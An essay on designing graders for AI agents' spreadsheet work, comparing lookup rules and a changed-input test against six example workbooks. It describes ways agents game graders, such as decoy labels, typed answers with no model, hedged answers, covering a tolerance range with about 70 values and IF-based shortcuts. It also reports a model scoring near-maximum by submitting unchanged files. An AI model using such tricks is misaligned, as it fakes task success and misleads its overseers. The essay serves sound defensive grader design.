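This requirement comes in two forms. Under the unique-match rule, the grader searches for a label and checks the value only if it finds exactly one candidate cell. Otherwise, it fails the workbook. Alternatively, the task can specify the answer's location in advance, so the grader doesn't need to search.

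### Strict matching in browser tests

Playwright, like Selenium, controls web browsers from code, and its *Locators* documentation describes a unique-match rule. A command that needs one element, such as a click on a button, stops with an error if the search matches several. Commands that suit several elements, such as counting them, still work. Developers can override the check by asking for the first or last match, but the documentation advises against it because a later change to the page could cause a click on the wrong element.

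Other tools make strictness optional. CodeceptJS's *Element Selection* describes a setting that raises an error when a search matches more than one element. Without it, the tool clicks the first match and gives no warning.

A strict search can reveal a second matching cell, as a Robot Framework forum post, *Browser Library*, shows. A tester had written a lookup that found a table column by its heading, "Host Name", and read the cell in the first row. It worked in a Selenium library but failed in a stricter one because two cells matched, one containing a computer's name and the other the number 1. The Selenium version had presumably been returning the first match and ignoring the second.

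In browser testing, the person who sees the error can usually rewrite the search that caused it. An agent being graded loses credit for an ambiguous search that the grader's author wrote. Strictness is therefore harder to justify in a grader than in a testing tool, unless the agent can prevent the ambiguity.

### The unique-match rule on the six workbooks

| Workbook | Did the task? | Candidate cells | Unique-match result |
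|---|---|---|---|
| A: one live answer | Yes | 1 | Pass |
| B: answer and linked summary | Yes | 2 | Fail |
| C: three scenarios | Yes | 3 | Fail |
| D: typed answer, wrong model | No | 2 | Fail |
| E: three treatments of debt | No | 3 | Fail |
| F: typed answer, no model | No | 1 | Pass |

The rule grades three of the six workbooks correctly, one fewer than first-match. It rejects D and E, but it also rejects the legitimate workbooks B and C and wrongly passes F.

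When a grader requires a single answer cell, the order of the cells no longer matters. E fails no matter where the agent puts the correct formula. Moving a decoy to a front sheet doesn't help the agent, and neither does hiding it, provided that the search includes hidden cells. Playwright also includes hidden elements by default, so a search for a button raises an error if the page has one visible button and one invisible one.

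The rule works much better against hedging than against decoys. To satisfy it, the agent behind E must remove two of its three answers and so commit to one treatment of the debt, as the task intended. The agent behind D only has to change the label beside 455.0 to "Shareholder proceeds". The typed 412.6 is then the only match, and the workbook passes.

A small change to the rule would let B pass. B's summary cell contains only a link, such as `=Model!D14`, so the grader could count that cell and the one it points to as one candidate. D would still fail because its number is typed in rather than linked to another cell.

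Some honest duplicates have no such link. *SpreadsheetBench 2* includes an expert-built cash flow statement with two rows labeled "Changes in Short Term Loans and Advances". For the 2026 financial year, the first shows −2.5 and the second 0.0. The statement is part of the benchmark's reference solution, but a grader that requires a unique match for that label would reject it.

### How loose matching creates duplicates

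The number of candidates also depends on how closely a label must match. Playwright's *Other locators* explains that one of its older text searches ignores case and looks for the text anywhere inside an element, so a search for "Log" also finds "Log in". In a workbook, the same kind of search for "Exit equity value" would also find "Exit equity value per share", a different quantity. If an agent added this useful row to workbook A, the workbook would fail a check it had passed before.

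A similarity threshold causes the same trouble. "Exit equity value per share" scores 0.77 against "Exit equity value" on Python's ratio, so any threshold low enough to admit "Equity value at exit" also admits it, along with "Exit enterprise value". A loose threshold may make a first-match grader read the wrong number, and it makes a unique-match grader reject a workbook for containing a related quantity. A full valuation model contains many related quantities.

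Exact matching avoids these accidental duplicates, but it finds no candidate in a workbook that uses the label "Equity value at exit", so that workbook fails. Peng and colleagues' text extractor searches in two stages, trying similar labels only if it finds no exact match. A search like this accepts some paraphrases and still ignores the per-share row in workbook A.

Even a label that occurs once may not identify one number. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also includes a model of a company buyout with a single "Equity Value" row in its returns table. The row has six values, one for each year from 2025 to 2030, including $8,266.0 million for 2026 and $19,673.9 million for 2030. A grader that counts only matching labels would find one match and miss that the row contains six numbers.

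### Qualified labels

A qualified label adds a sheet, scenario or period to the label so that it matches only one cell. In the buyout model, "Equity Value, 2030" identifies one number. In workbook C, the grader would look for "Exit equity value" in the base case and find only 412.6. C would therefore pass under the unique-match rule, regardless of the order of its scenarios.

Playwright recommends the same approach for web pages. In its example, a shop page lists two products, each with a button labelled "Add to cart". The developer narrows the search to the list item containing "Product 2", then looks for the button inside that item. The developer can also check that exactly one item contains "Product 2" before going further.

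The method is harder to apply to spreadsheets. A web page's code records which list item contains which button, but a worksheet doesn't record which block each row in workbook C belongs to. The grader has to infer that the base case starts at the cell reading "Base" and ends at the one reading "Upside", and a blank row or a scenario called "Management case" could make it infer the wrong rows. If the scenarios are side by side, the grader must instead find the row by its label and the column by its heading.

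It's more reliable to have the agent write the qualification into the label. For example, the task could ask for one cell labelled "Exit equity value (base case)". The grader could then find the value without relying on the layout, as long as it doesn't delete bracketed text when it normalises labels.

Qualified labels still prevent hedging. The agent that produced E could label one formula as the base case, but that would commit it to an answer. If it labelled all three that way, the grader would find three matches and reject the workbook. Qualified labels still don't stop decoys, because the agent can put the full label next to a typed number.

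Some scenario models avoid duplicates by using a switch, a single input that changes the whole workbook from one case to another. Vals AI expects a model with several cases to have one. If workbook C had a switch instead of three blocks, it would contain one "Exit equity value" cell, and the number in it would depend on the selected case. The task would then have to say which case to leave selected, because an agent that left the switch on "Upside" would submit 492.6 and fail.

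### Whether the task must state the rule

An agent that receives only the valuation task has no reason to think that repeating a label is wrong. Common practice and some agents' instructions encourage it. If the grader rejects workbook B without warning, the score reflects both the quality of the model and a rule the agent didn't know.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* sets a reasonable standard of fairness by requiring each task to have a single solution that someone can reach from the starting workbook and instructions alone. Two finance professionals who did not write the task try to solve it without seeing the reference workbook. A grader's author could run the same test on a unique-match rule by giving the prompt to two analysts. If either returned something like B or C, the rule would be rejecting competent work, and the prompt would need to change.

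Even specialists have to work to write clear instructions. About 80 of the benchmark's roughly 400 candidate tasks were left out of the final set, and 96 of the 321 released tasks needed repairs before release. Ambiguity was only one possible reason, since reviewers also checked for faulty files and overly simple tasks.

A professional should know to give one clear answer, and a client who asked for the exit equity value could be annoyed to receive three. That is a good reason to reject E. But B also gives one clear answer, although it appears in two places, and a client would probably prefer B to A.

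Stating a first-match rule would show a dishonest agent where to put a decoy. Stating a unique-match rule would only show it that competing labels must be removed, which helps the agent behind D but not the one behind E. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't protect it for long in training. If some attempts at a task happened to use the label once and passed, while others repeated it and failed, GRPO would reinforce using it once. The agent might then stop writing summary sheets altogether, even when a user wants one.

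The agent could also check for ambiguity before it submits. SheetSpec, a Python package for testing workbooks made by agents, supports this workflow. The user writes the acceptance rules, the agent builds the workbook, and the program lists any violations by sheet, cell or range so that the agent can fix them and rerun the test. A unique-match grader could offer a similar check that lists only the matching cells, for example "2 cells match: Summary C4 and Model D14". This would let the agents behind B and C fix their labels without revealing the expected value. It would equally help the agent behind D find the label it needs to change.

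### Agreed answer cells

If the task can specify how many labels to write, it can also specify where to put the answer. The most restrictive way to do this is to give the agent a template, a partly built workbook with empty cells to fill.

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), the predecessor of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, gives an example in which the agent must extract part of a text string from each cell in a column. The task specifies cells B3 to B14 for the results so that only one answer is correct.

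*SpreadsheetBench 2* applies the idea to whole financial models. Experts build a complete workbook, then remove parts of it or insert errors, and the agent has to restore it. The grader compares the starting and complete workbooks and treats every cell whose value or formula must change as a target cell. Tasks average about 594 target cells. The agent doesn't receive a list of them, but the gaps in the workbook and the written instructions show where most of the changes belong.

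The benchmark reports two scores for these tasks. "Modification" is the share of target cells with the right calculated value, and "accuracy" is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook matches the reference. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, got 89.7% of the target cells right in financial modelling but matched the whole workbook in only 34% of tasks.

The accuracy score also covers cells that the agent should have left alone. Ma and colleagues say on the project's website that every required change must be correct and all other cells must stay as they were. Read literally, this rule prevents hedging, because a second answer in a blank cell would fail the workbook, but so would a harmless note or an extra line of working.

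Chi and colleagues also attach a list of sheets and cell ranges to every training task, but use it "for reward computation only". The agent never sees the list, so the instruction has to make clear where the answer goes. In one published example, the instruction is to fill cell D1 on Sheet1.

A named range is less restrictive than a fixed address. Excel lets users name cells, so the task can require the agent to give its answer cell a specific name, such as `Exit_Equity_Value`. The agent can then lay out the workbook as it likes, and the grader looks up the name instead of searching for a label. Playwright has a similar feature called test IDs, which are hidden identifiers that developers attach to parts of a page. Its documentation describes them as the most resilient way to find an element because they keep working when the visible text changes.

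With named ranges, Excel allows the same name to exist separately on different sheets, and a name can hold a typed constant instead of referring to a cell. The grader should therefore require one name for the whole workbook that refers to a single cell. Excel updates the name's reference when a user inserts rows, but openpyxl does not, so an agent that uses openpyxl to insert a row after defining the name may leave it pointing to the wrong number.

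The third option is to require a results sheet. The task might ask for a sheet called "Results" with the exit equity value in B2, linked to the cell where the agent calculated it. Poeltl and colleagues' sheet of questions works similarly.

With any of these arrangements, the agent behind E can submit only one of its three values. If it can't tell them apart, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly, however it places its labels. B and C both pass, because the grader never reads their other copies of the label.

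### Scores with and without a template

Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark runs every task in two modes. Template mode requires an exact match with a reference model, while Scratch mode uses a rubric that gives partial credit for numbers, formulas and presentation. The tasks come from investment banking and private equity, and each would take a human expert at least five hours.

Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 of the benchmark with version 1.1, which uses a different model, GPT-6 Luna, to judge the rubric. The scores below come from the archived version 1.0, as of 20 October 2026.

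| Model | Overall | Template | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9% | 81.4% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.7% | 80.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 74.8% | 69.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52.9% | 38.3% | 67.3% |

The sixteen highest-ranked models all did better with the template, while most of the others did better without it. Vals AI attributes the lower Template scores to the need to match the reference model's structure cell by cell. Grok 4.5, which ranks 53rd of 77, has the largest gap, at 29 points, and the five lowest-ranked models all have gaps of less than 8 points. These figures don't support Vals AI's claim that the gap is widest for the weakest models.

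The two modes differ in how they award marks as well as in who designs the layout, so these scores don't isolate the effect of a fixed layout. Still, the choice of mode seems to affect how models compare. Grok 4.5 is less than 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra in Scratch mode and more than 36 behind in Template mode.

### What a template leaves untested

The main objection to templates is that designing the workbook is part of an analyst's job. An analyst has to decide which sheets to create, how to separate inputs from calculations, and how to make the result easy to follow, but an agent that only fills in blanks makes none of these decisions. Vals AI considers layout as important as the numbers and formulas, and scores presentation separately in Scratch mode. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 81% for presentation, compared with 64% for numerical values.

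A template instead tests whether an agent can work within someone else's design. *SpreadsheetBench 2* describes a banking model in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells. It used correct textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but they referred to the wrong rows, and only 3 of about 73 cells were right. This failure matters because analysts often inherit other people's models, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent could have built a sound model of its own.

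If a grader needs only a few numbers, a results sheet avoids most of the conflict. The agent designs the model freely, then adds one small sheet that links to the answers. Tasks already impose much larger restrictions. In Vals AI's sample task, for example, the prompt names the four sheets the agent must build and describes much of what goes on each.

The results sheet can reveal part of the solution, though. If it has rows for "Exit EBITDA", "Net debt at exit" and "Exit equity value", the agent can see from them that it should deduct the debt, and the agent behind E would not have had to wonder whether to do so. Listing only the final answer avoids this hint, but then the grader can't give partial credit for the earlier steps.

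An agent may also build a correct model but put the answer in the wrong place. Choosing the wrong target cells was one of the two main causes of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 on *SpreadsheetBench 2*. If the prompt clearly says "Results, cell B2", failing such a workbook is still fair, since the agent could have followed the instruction. The false rejection is also easy to diagnose, because the grader can report that B2 was empty.

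### A typed number in the agreed cell

An agreed location removes the need for labels, and therefore removes decoy labels in the strict sense. But checking the value in that cell doesn't show where the number came from. The agent behind F can type 412.6 into B2 of the results sheet and pass, and so can the agent behind D, even though its model still calculates 455.0.

Chi and colleagues show a successful attempt in which the agent copied the number 15100 from one sheet into the target cell on another. This was reasonable because the task was to import a value. However, their grader compares recalculated values, so it would also have accepted a typed 15100 on a task that called for a formula.

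A fixed location makes the formula easy to inspect. SheetSpec lets the user require formulas in a given range. Requiring only a formula would be easy to get around, because Excel accepts `=412.6` as one. Tracelight (2026), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, goes further in its own benchmark. The benchmark compares the formula in each requested cell with the reference and gives no credit for a correct number that was typed in. Its main score doesn't count damage to the rest of the workbook, and the benchmark ranks the company's own product first.

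## The case for checking every match

An agreed answer cell helps only if the task's author specified one. A grader that has only a label to search for can read every match instead of choosing one, but it then needs a rule for combining the results. The any-match rule passes a workbook if at least one candidate cell holds the expected value, while the all-match rule passes it only if every candidate cell does.

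The code for the two rules is almost the same:

```
values  = find_candidates(workbook, "Exit equity value")
correct = [abs(x - expected) <= margin for x in values]

any_match = any(correct)
all_match = len(values) > 0 and all(correct)
```

The last line checks the length because Python's `all` returns True for an empty list. Without that check, a workbook with no matching label would pass.

### Any-match and all-match on the six workbooks

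| Workbook | Did the task? | Values beside the label | Any-match | All-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one live answer | Yes | 412.6 | Pass | Pass |
| B: answer and linked summary | Yes | 412.6, 412.6 | Pass | Pass |
| C: three scenarios | Yes | 412.6, 332.6, 492.6 | Pass | Fail |
| D: typed answer, wrong model | No | 412.6, 455.0 | Pass | Fail |
| E: three treatments of debt | No | 455.0, 412.6, 640.0 | Pass | Fail |
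| F: typed answer, no model | No | 412.6 | Pass | Pass |

Any-match passes all six workbooks because 412.6 appears beside the label in each, so it grades the three honest ones correctly and the other three incorrectly. All-match grades four correctly. It catches D and E but wrongly rejects C and wrongly passes F.

Last-match gave the same results as all-match only because of the order of the cells. If E's correct formula came last, last-match would pass E, but all-match would still reject it. All-match also improves on unique-match by accepting B, without tracing the link between the summary and the model.

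If every rule works from the same candidate cells, a workbook that passes all-match will also pass first-match, last-match and random choice. A workbook that passes any of those will also pass any-match. Any-match therefore has the fewest false rejections and the most false passes of these rules.

### What any-match forgives

That leniency is useful when nobody knows how the agent will lay out its work. Workbook C passes whether its base case comes first, second or third. If a model shows the equity value for each of five possible sale years, a grader that reads the whole row will find the value for the right year wherever it is. A summary that repeats the answer in thousands, as 412,600, doesn't cause a failure as long as the model's own cell is in millions.

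If an any-match check fails even though the grader found the label, the expected value was not beside any copy of that label, so the author can rule out sheet order as the cause.

The rule is easiest to defend for a one-off comparison of agents that know nothing about the grader and so have no reason to write extra values to satisfy it, but even then an honest mistake can pass. Suppose the agent behind workbook D types no decoy, but follows ordinary professional practice and adds a row to its faulty model showing the exit equity value at multiples from 7.0 to 9.0, in steps of 0.5. With the wrong debt of 185.0, the values are 375.0, 415.0, 455.0, 495.0 and 535.0. The second is within 1% of 412.6, so a grader that reads the whole row passes the workbook.

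### How many values cover a whole range

An agent that knows the rule, and knows only that the answer lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, can space out enough values to guarantee that one of them passes. The number of values it needs depends on the tolerance t, written as a fraction (0.01 for 1%).

1. The grader accepts a value x when it lies between (1 − t) and (1 + t) times the expected value.
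2. Turned round, this means that x passes for any expected value from x/(1 + t) to x/(1 − t). At 1%, for example, 412.6 passes for every expected value from 408.5 to 416.8.
3. The top of that interval is (1 + t)/(1 − t) times the bottom. Call this ratio r. At 1% it is about 1.0202.
4. To leave no gap, the agent starts each interval where the previous one ended. Its first value is L(1 + t), and each later value is r times the one before.
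5. After n values, the intervals reach from L to L × rⁿ. The agent needs L × rⁿ to be at least U, so

n ≥ ln(U/L) / ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)), rounded up to a whole number.

For a range of 200 to 800, ln(U/L) is ln 4, or 1.386. At a 1% tolerance, the denominator is 0.0200, which gives 69.3, so the agent needs 70 values. At 5%, the denominator is 0.1001, and 14 values are enough. The 1% list begins 202.0, 206.1, 210.2, and its 37th value is 415.0, which passes because it is within 1% of the expected 412.6.

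The formula requires both limits to be positive. The number of values depends only on the ratio of the limits, so covering 20 to 80 also takes 70 values, and doubling the upper limit adds about 35 more.

A tighter tolerance makes the list longer but still practical. At one part in a million, the margin *AIDABench* allows, the agent would need 693,148 values. These fit in one column of an Excel sheet, which has 1,048,576 rows, and a short Python loop can write them with a label beside each. Anyone who opened the file would notice the list at once, but a grader's pass-or-fail result would not show it.

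Values that cover a narrower range are easier to disguise. With a 1% tolerance, 20 values cover the range from C's downside of 332.6 to its upside of 492.6, and they would fit in a four-by-five sensitivity table. The author could limit the number of matches, but a limit low enough to reject the table might still accept the three answers in workbook E.

### What a hedge earns under each rule

The agent behind E doesn't need to cover a range, because it has narrowed the answer to three ways of treating the debt. Suppose an agent in this position gives its three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one of them is correct, and they are too far apart for a wrong one to pass. The table shows the agent's chance of passing if it submits the likeliest answer, the two likeliest, or all three under the same label.

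| Rule | Likeliest answer only | Likeliest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-match | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| First-match, likeliest answer first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Unique-match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All-match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under any-match, each extra answer gives the agent another chance to be right, and wrong answers carry no penalty. The agent therefore always has a reason to add another, even one with a 1% chance of being right.

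An agent gains nothing by hedging under first-match, and it does worse if it puts a less likely answer first. Extra answers that come later do no harm, so the agent has no reason to remove them. Under random choice it has a mild reason, because the average of the three probabilities is always below the highest one. Under the last two rules it has a strong reason, because a hedge with two different answers contains at least one wrong value and always fails.

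Unique-match and all-match give different results when an agent writes the same answer twice. If it puts its most likely answer in the model and again on a summary sheet, it still has a 0.5 chance of passing under all-match, but it always fails under a strict unique-match rule.

### Text graders that accept a list of answers

Benchmarks that grade text have a close equivalent of any-match called substring matching, in which the grader looks for the expected text anywhere in the agent's response. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of tests for benchmark design, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One item is whether a substring grader is "robust against systematically listing all possible answers". They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and marked two, τ-bench and WebArena, as failing this item.

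Zhu and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, which evaluates customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. An agent that output all the data scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. An agent that did nothing scored 38% and 6.0%, because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, and the grader often checks only that the database has not changed. Listing everything therefore added just 2 and 3.6 percentage points. These gains match the share of tasks whose expected answer, according to Zhu and colleagues, is text copied straight from the database, so the exploit worked on the few tasks where it applied.

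For WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the evidence is weaker. The paper warns that an agent could satisfy the substring grader by reproducing a site's contents, but in its worked example the agent didn't list several possible answers, and the error came from a language model acting as judge. The task asked how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and WebArena accepted it. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, also attributes the error to the judge. The paper estimates that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4 to 5.2%, but it doesn't separate the effect of listing from that of the judge.

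An open training project, *Financial Task Environment*, comes closer to spreadsheet grading. Its first version has ten tasks based on real company workbooks. In three of them, the agent answers a question in text, and the grader extracts numbers from the response, allows a 5% tolerance and looks for matching keywords. The project's description does not specify how the grader treats several numbers, so this is not a confirmed case of any-match. If one correct number among several were enough, an agent that knew only that a count lay between 20 and 320 could cover the range with 28 numbers. In the other seven tasks, the agent edits a workbook and the grader compares it with a reference cell by cell, so adding an extra label would not help the agent.

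The project developer's list of known ways to cheat its graders doesn't mention listing several numbers, but it does include a different exploit that a model actually used. As bpHigh reports in *Edits log*, the model Kimi K2.5 submitted two PowerPoint files unchanged in April 2026 and scored 0.998 and 0.971 out of a maximum of 0.999. The grader averaged over every shape in the presentation. In one of the files, only 2 of 55 shapes needed to change, so the other 53 accounted for nearly all the credit. bpHigh then changed the grader to give an unedited file 0.001.

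OpenEnv's *FinQA Environment*, which asks questions about American company filings, avoids most of the problem by having the agent put its final answer in a box at the end of the response. The grader reads the number from that box and allows a 1% relative tolerance. Figures elsewhere in the agent's working earn no credit, but the grader still needs a rule for a box that contains two numbers.

### Agreement as a requirement

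The argument for checking every match is that a workbook should not give two different answers to the same question. Some graders already apply this standard to lists. Wolfram's *"Number" (Comparison Method)* gives an example in which a user submits 44, 17 and 23 as prime numbers. The answer-checking function assesses each number separately, but by default one wrong entry makes the overall result incorrect.

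Company reporting has the most developed version of the standard. Many companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure. With Inline XBRL, the tags sit inside the document that people read. The same figure often appears more than once, for instance when revenue is in the main accounts and again in a note that breaks it down. XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0* (2025) accepts this as legitimate and considers it best practice to tag every occurrence. It sorts duplicate numbers into these classes, shown here with the exit equity value:

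| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The same value, stated to the same precision | 412.6 and 412.6 |
| Consistent | Values that could all be roundings of one number | 412.6 and 413 |
| Inconsistent | Values that could not | 412.6 and 455.0 |

Complete duplicates also count as consistent. Software tests for consistency by working out the interval that each rounded figure could represent and checking that the intervals overlap. In the note's example, a report gives 2,500 to the nearest hundred in one place and 2,000 to the nearest thousand in another. The first could stand for anything from 2,450 to 2,550, and the second for anything from 1,500 to 2,500, so both could be roundings of a number between 2,450 and 2,500.

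Two figures stated to the same precision must also be equal. Otherwise 2,000 and 3,000, both rounded to the nearest thousand, would count as consistent because their intervals touch at 2,500.

XBRL International considers an inconsistent pair of numbers "almost certainly indicative of an error". In its advice on European filings, *ESEF errors and common pitfalls*, it adds that a reader cannot know which value is correct. This is a good reason to reject workbook D even if the agent meant no harm, because a client would find both 412.6 and 455.0 under the same label. Software can also enforce the standard. Arelle's *Fact Deduplication* describes a setting in its XBRL checker that warns about inconsistent duplicates but not harmless repetition.

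An all-match grader with a tolerance runs a similar but cruder check, because it compares each value with the expected one and never with the other values. With a 5% tolerance and an expected equity value of 412.6, it would accept a workbook that gave 395 in one place and 430 in another. With a 1% tolerance, two accepted values can differ by at most 8.3. A grader that needs a loose tolerance could add the XBRL test to check that the copies agree with each other.

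### Where all-match goes wrong

Workbook C would not fail under the XBRL standard, because two tagged figures count as duplicates only if their other details, such as the company and the period, also match. A tag can also record a scenario. A plain spreadsheet label records none of this, so unless the labels are qualified, the all-match check requires agreement between three numbers that should differ.

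Other workbooks made in good faith fail for the same reason. The expert-built cash flow statement in *SpreadsheetBench 2* has two rows with the same name, one containing −2.5 and the other 0.0, so it would fail whichever number was the expected answer. So would a workbook that gave the answer in millions on one sheet and in thousands on another. Loose label matching makes the problem worse, as it does under unique-match.

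The opposite danger is that the comparison misses a conflicting value. Suppose the agent behind D builds its workbook with openpyxl and nobody recalculates the file. A grader reading cached values finds a blank where the model's 455.0 should be. If the grader skips blanks, it sees only the decoy and passes the workbook. Skipping error messages causes the same problem. A grader should therefore recalculate the file first, then fail the workbook if any labelled answer is still blank or shows an error.

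XBRL's older rules for checking that items add up to their total had a comparable gap. Software skipped the check if any figure had a duplicate, even one that agreed with it. XBRL International now recommends newer rules that handle duplicates properly.

An agent that understands all-match can still get a decoy past it by renaming the conflicting label, as it could under unique-match.

Since both rules read the same cells, a grader can run them together with almost no extra computation. It can fail any workbook that fails any-match, pass any that passes all-match, and send the rest to a slower check. Of the six examples, C, D and E would go to the slower check, where a person or a better program could separate the honest scenarios from the other two. F would pass without that check, because detecting it requires finding out how the number got into the cell.

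## The case for checking how the number was calculated

Workbook F, with its typed 412.6 and no model, passes under every lookup rule, and an agreed answer cell doesn't stop it either.

To catch F, a grader has to check the calculation as well as the result. The answer should come from a model whose results change when its assumptions change, which Poeltl and colleagues rate "ultra important". Their marking scheme penalises a workbook if typed values or a rigid layout force the user to rework it by hand.

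A program can look for a formula in the answer cell, trace the formula's references back to the inputs, or change an input and see whether the answer updates correctly. Each check is harder to fool than the one before it.

### Looking for a formula

The simplest check is whether the answer cell contains a formula. The grader reads the cell with openpyxl and looks for an equals sign at the start. Workbook A passes and F fails, and the grader doesn't need to recalculate anything.

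Lu and colleagues use code to detect forecasts that the agent typed instead of calculating. This is one of eight serious faults that cap a workbook's total score. In their example of a cap, a workbook passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. Averaging would have given it 60 out of 100, but the cap lowered its score to 40. A grader of exit equity values could also cap the score when the calculation is missing. If it instead gave half the marks for the value and half for the formula, F would earn 50% without a model.

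But `=412.6` would pass this check too. The grader could reject formulas that refer to no other cell, but then the agent could type 412.6 on a hidden sheet and link to it. Workbook B's legitimate summary cell is also just a link, so the grader can't reject links outright and has to follow them.

### Tracing references back to the inputs

To trace a formula, the grader lists the cells it refers to, then the cells those refer to, and so on until it reaches cells without formulas. It then checks whether the list includes the required inputs. In workbook A, D14 refers directly to the exit EBITDA, the exit multiple and the net debt at exit. In workbook B, the summary cell leads to the same three inputs through the model. The link to a hidden 412.6 leads only to that number, so it fails.

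Tracing also shows what is wrong with two formulas in workbook E. One leads to the debt at entry, and the other to no debt figure at all. But the correct formula leads to all three required inputs, so E would still pass if the grader required only one good match.

Programs can trace references in real workbooks as well as in tidy examples. Uniyal and colleagues did this for a different purpose: to work out the order in which a user could have added the formulas and charts in existing files. They counted one object as depending on another if it used cells that the other had filled.

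However, tracing shows only which cells a formula refers to. The formula `=412.6+0*(D11+D12+D13)` refers to every required input but multiplies their sum by zero, so the inputs don't affect the result. Tracing can also lead to honest work being rejected. Analysts sometimes use Excel's INDIRECT function, which builds a cell address from text, to switch between scenario sheets. A simple tracing program would miss the reference and report that the answer didn't depend on the input.

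### The changed-input test

A grader can avoid interpreting the formula by testing what it does. The changed-input test alters an input, recalculates the workbook, and checks that the answer moves to the new correct value. For the example task, it works like this:

1. Recalculate the workbook and note which candidate cells hold 412.6, within tolerance.
2. In a copy, change the exit multiple from 8 to 9 and recalculate.
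3. Work out the new expected value, which is 80 × 9 − 227.4 = 492.6.
4. Check whether the cells noted in step 1 now hold 492.6.

The table shows the results of combining this test with any-match or all-match. In workbook C, the grader changes only the base case's multiple.

| Workbook | Did the task? | Values at a multiple of 8 | Values at a multiple of 9 | Any-match with test | All-match with test |
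|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one live answer | Yes | 412.6 | 492.6 | Pass | Pass |
| B: answer and linked summary | Yes | 412.6, 412.6 | 492.6, 492.6 | Pass | Pass |
| C: three scenarios | Yes | 412.6, 332.6, 492.6 | 492.6, 332.6, 492.6 | Pass | Fail |
| D: typed answer, wrong model | No | 412.6, 455.0 | 412.6, 535.0 | Fail | Fail |
| E: three treatments of debt | No | 455.0, 412.6, 640.0 | 535.0, 492.6, 720.0 | Pass | Fail |
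| F: typed answer, no model | No | 412.6 | 412.6 | Fail | Fail |

Workbooks D and F both fail because their typed numbers stay at 412.6. A workbook with the formula that multiplies its inputs by zero would also fail.

Each combination grades five of the six workbooks correctly. Any-match still passes E, because E's correct formula correctly changes to 492.6. All-match still rejects C for its legitimate scenarios. Checking the calculation therefore catches typed numbers, but a grader also needs a lookup rule that handles hedging. First-match with the test would grade all six correctly, but only because C's base case comes first and E's correct formula doesn't. Combining the test with an agreed answer cell is safer. C would pass whatever the order of its scenarios, D and F would fail, and the agent behind E would have to choose one formula before submitting.

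The grader must check the same cells before and after the change. If it searched again for 492.6, it would find that number in C's upside case, even if the base case were a typed value. The list of 70 typed numbers in the previous section would also pass, because its 46th value, 496.9, is close enough to 492.6.

### Choosing what to change

The change has to be large enough to move the correct answer outside the tolerance. For example, raising the multiple from 8.0 to 8.05 moves the correct answer only to 416.6, so a typed 412.6 would still pass with a 1% tolerance.

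The new value should also be hard to predict. If an agent learned that the grader always changes the multiple to 9, it could write `=IF(D12=9,492.6,412.6)`. The grader can prevent this by drawing a new multiple at random for each test. For example, a multiple of 8.7 gives 468.6.

Changing one input isn't enough. The formula `=412.6+80*(D12-8)` gives the correct answer when only the multiple changes, but it ignores the EBITDA and debt cells. If the grader raises the debt to 250, the correct answer falls to 390.0 and this formula still gives 412.6. Changing all three inputs together catches the shortcut with a single extra recalculation. With EBITDA of 90, a multiple of 9 and debt of 250, the answer should be 560.0, but the shortcut gives 492.6. Changing the inputs separately takes longer but shows which ones have no effect.

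The test can also catch a formula that was written in good faith but gave the right answer by luck, such as the one Yen and colleagues found, which summed the wrong four quarters. Changing a quarter that the formula had wrongly left out would have revealed the mistake, because the answer would have stayed the same.

The grader doesn't always need an agreed answer to run the test. Professional valuations of the same company often differ widely. In 14 comparisons by Lu and colleagues of analysts' models built from the same year's data, no two share prices agreed within 10%. But in any model that values a company at a multiple of EBITDA, raising the multiple by 1 should raise the equity value by the exit EBITDA. The increase is 80 in workbook A and would be 90 in a more optimistic analyst's model. The grader can check this relationship and assess the quality of the forecast in another part of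 the marking scheme.

### Marking students' spreadsheets

Accounting teachers used the changed-input test decades before anyone trained spreadsheet agents. Blayney's *Use of a Spreadsheet Based Marking System for Assisting Learning and Assessment* describes a program used in courses at the University of Sydney in 1994 and 1995. The program, which ran in Lotus 1-2-3, an early rival to Excel, marked every question twice. It first compared the student's answers with a model solution to give an "Accounting Mark". It then changed the data in the question and compared the new results with a second solution to give a "Spreadsheet Mark". Instructors who cared only about the accounting could set the Spreadsheet Mark to zero.

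Blayney also describes a way to avoid penalising one mistake several times. The program marks the answers in order and replaces any wrong one with the correct number before it marks the next. If the later formulas are sound, they then produce the right results and earn credit. In workbook D, the program would replace the debt of 185.0 with 227.4. The model's answer would then change from 455.0 to 412.6, showing that the debt was its only error.

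By 2004, the university had used the method for more than ten years and had moved it to Excel. *Automated formative feedback and summative assessment using individualised spreadsheet assignments* (Blayney and Freeman, 2004) describes how the program gave each student a separate file. It could vary the figures in the question, and it inserted up to ten hidden rows and columns to shift the cells' positions. This made it harder to copy a classmate's cells. The program still changed the data during marking, and it could tell students when they had entered the right value without a formula.

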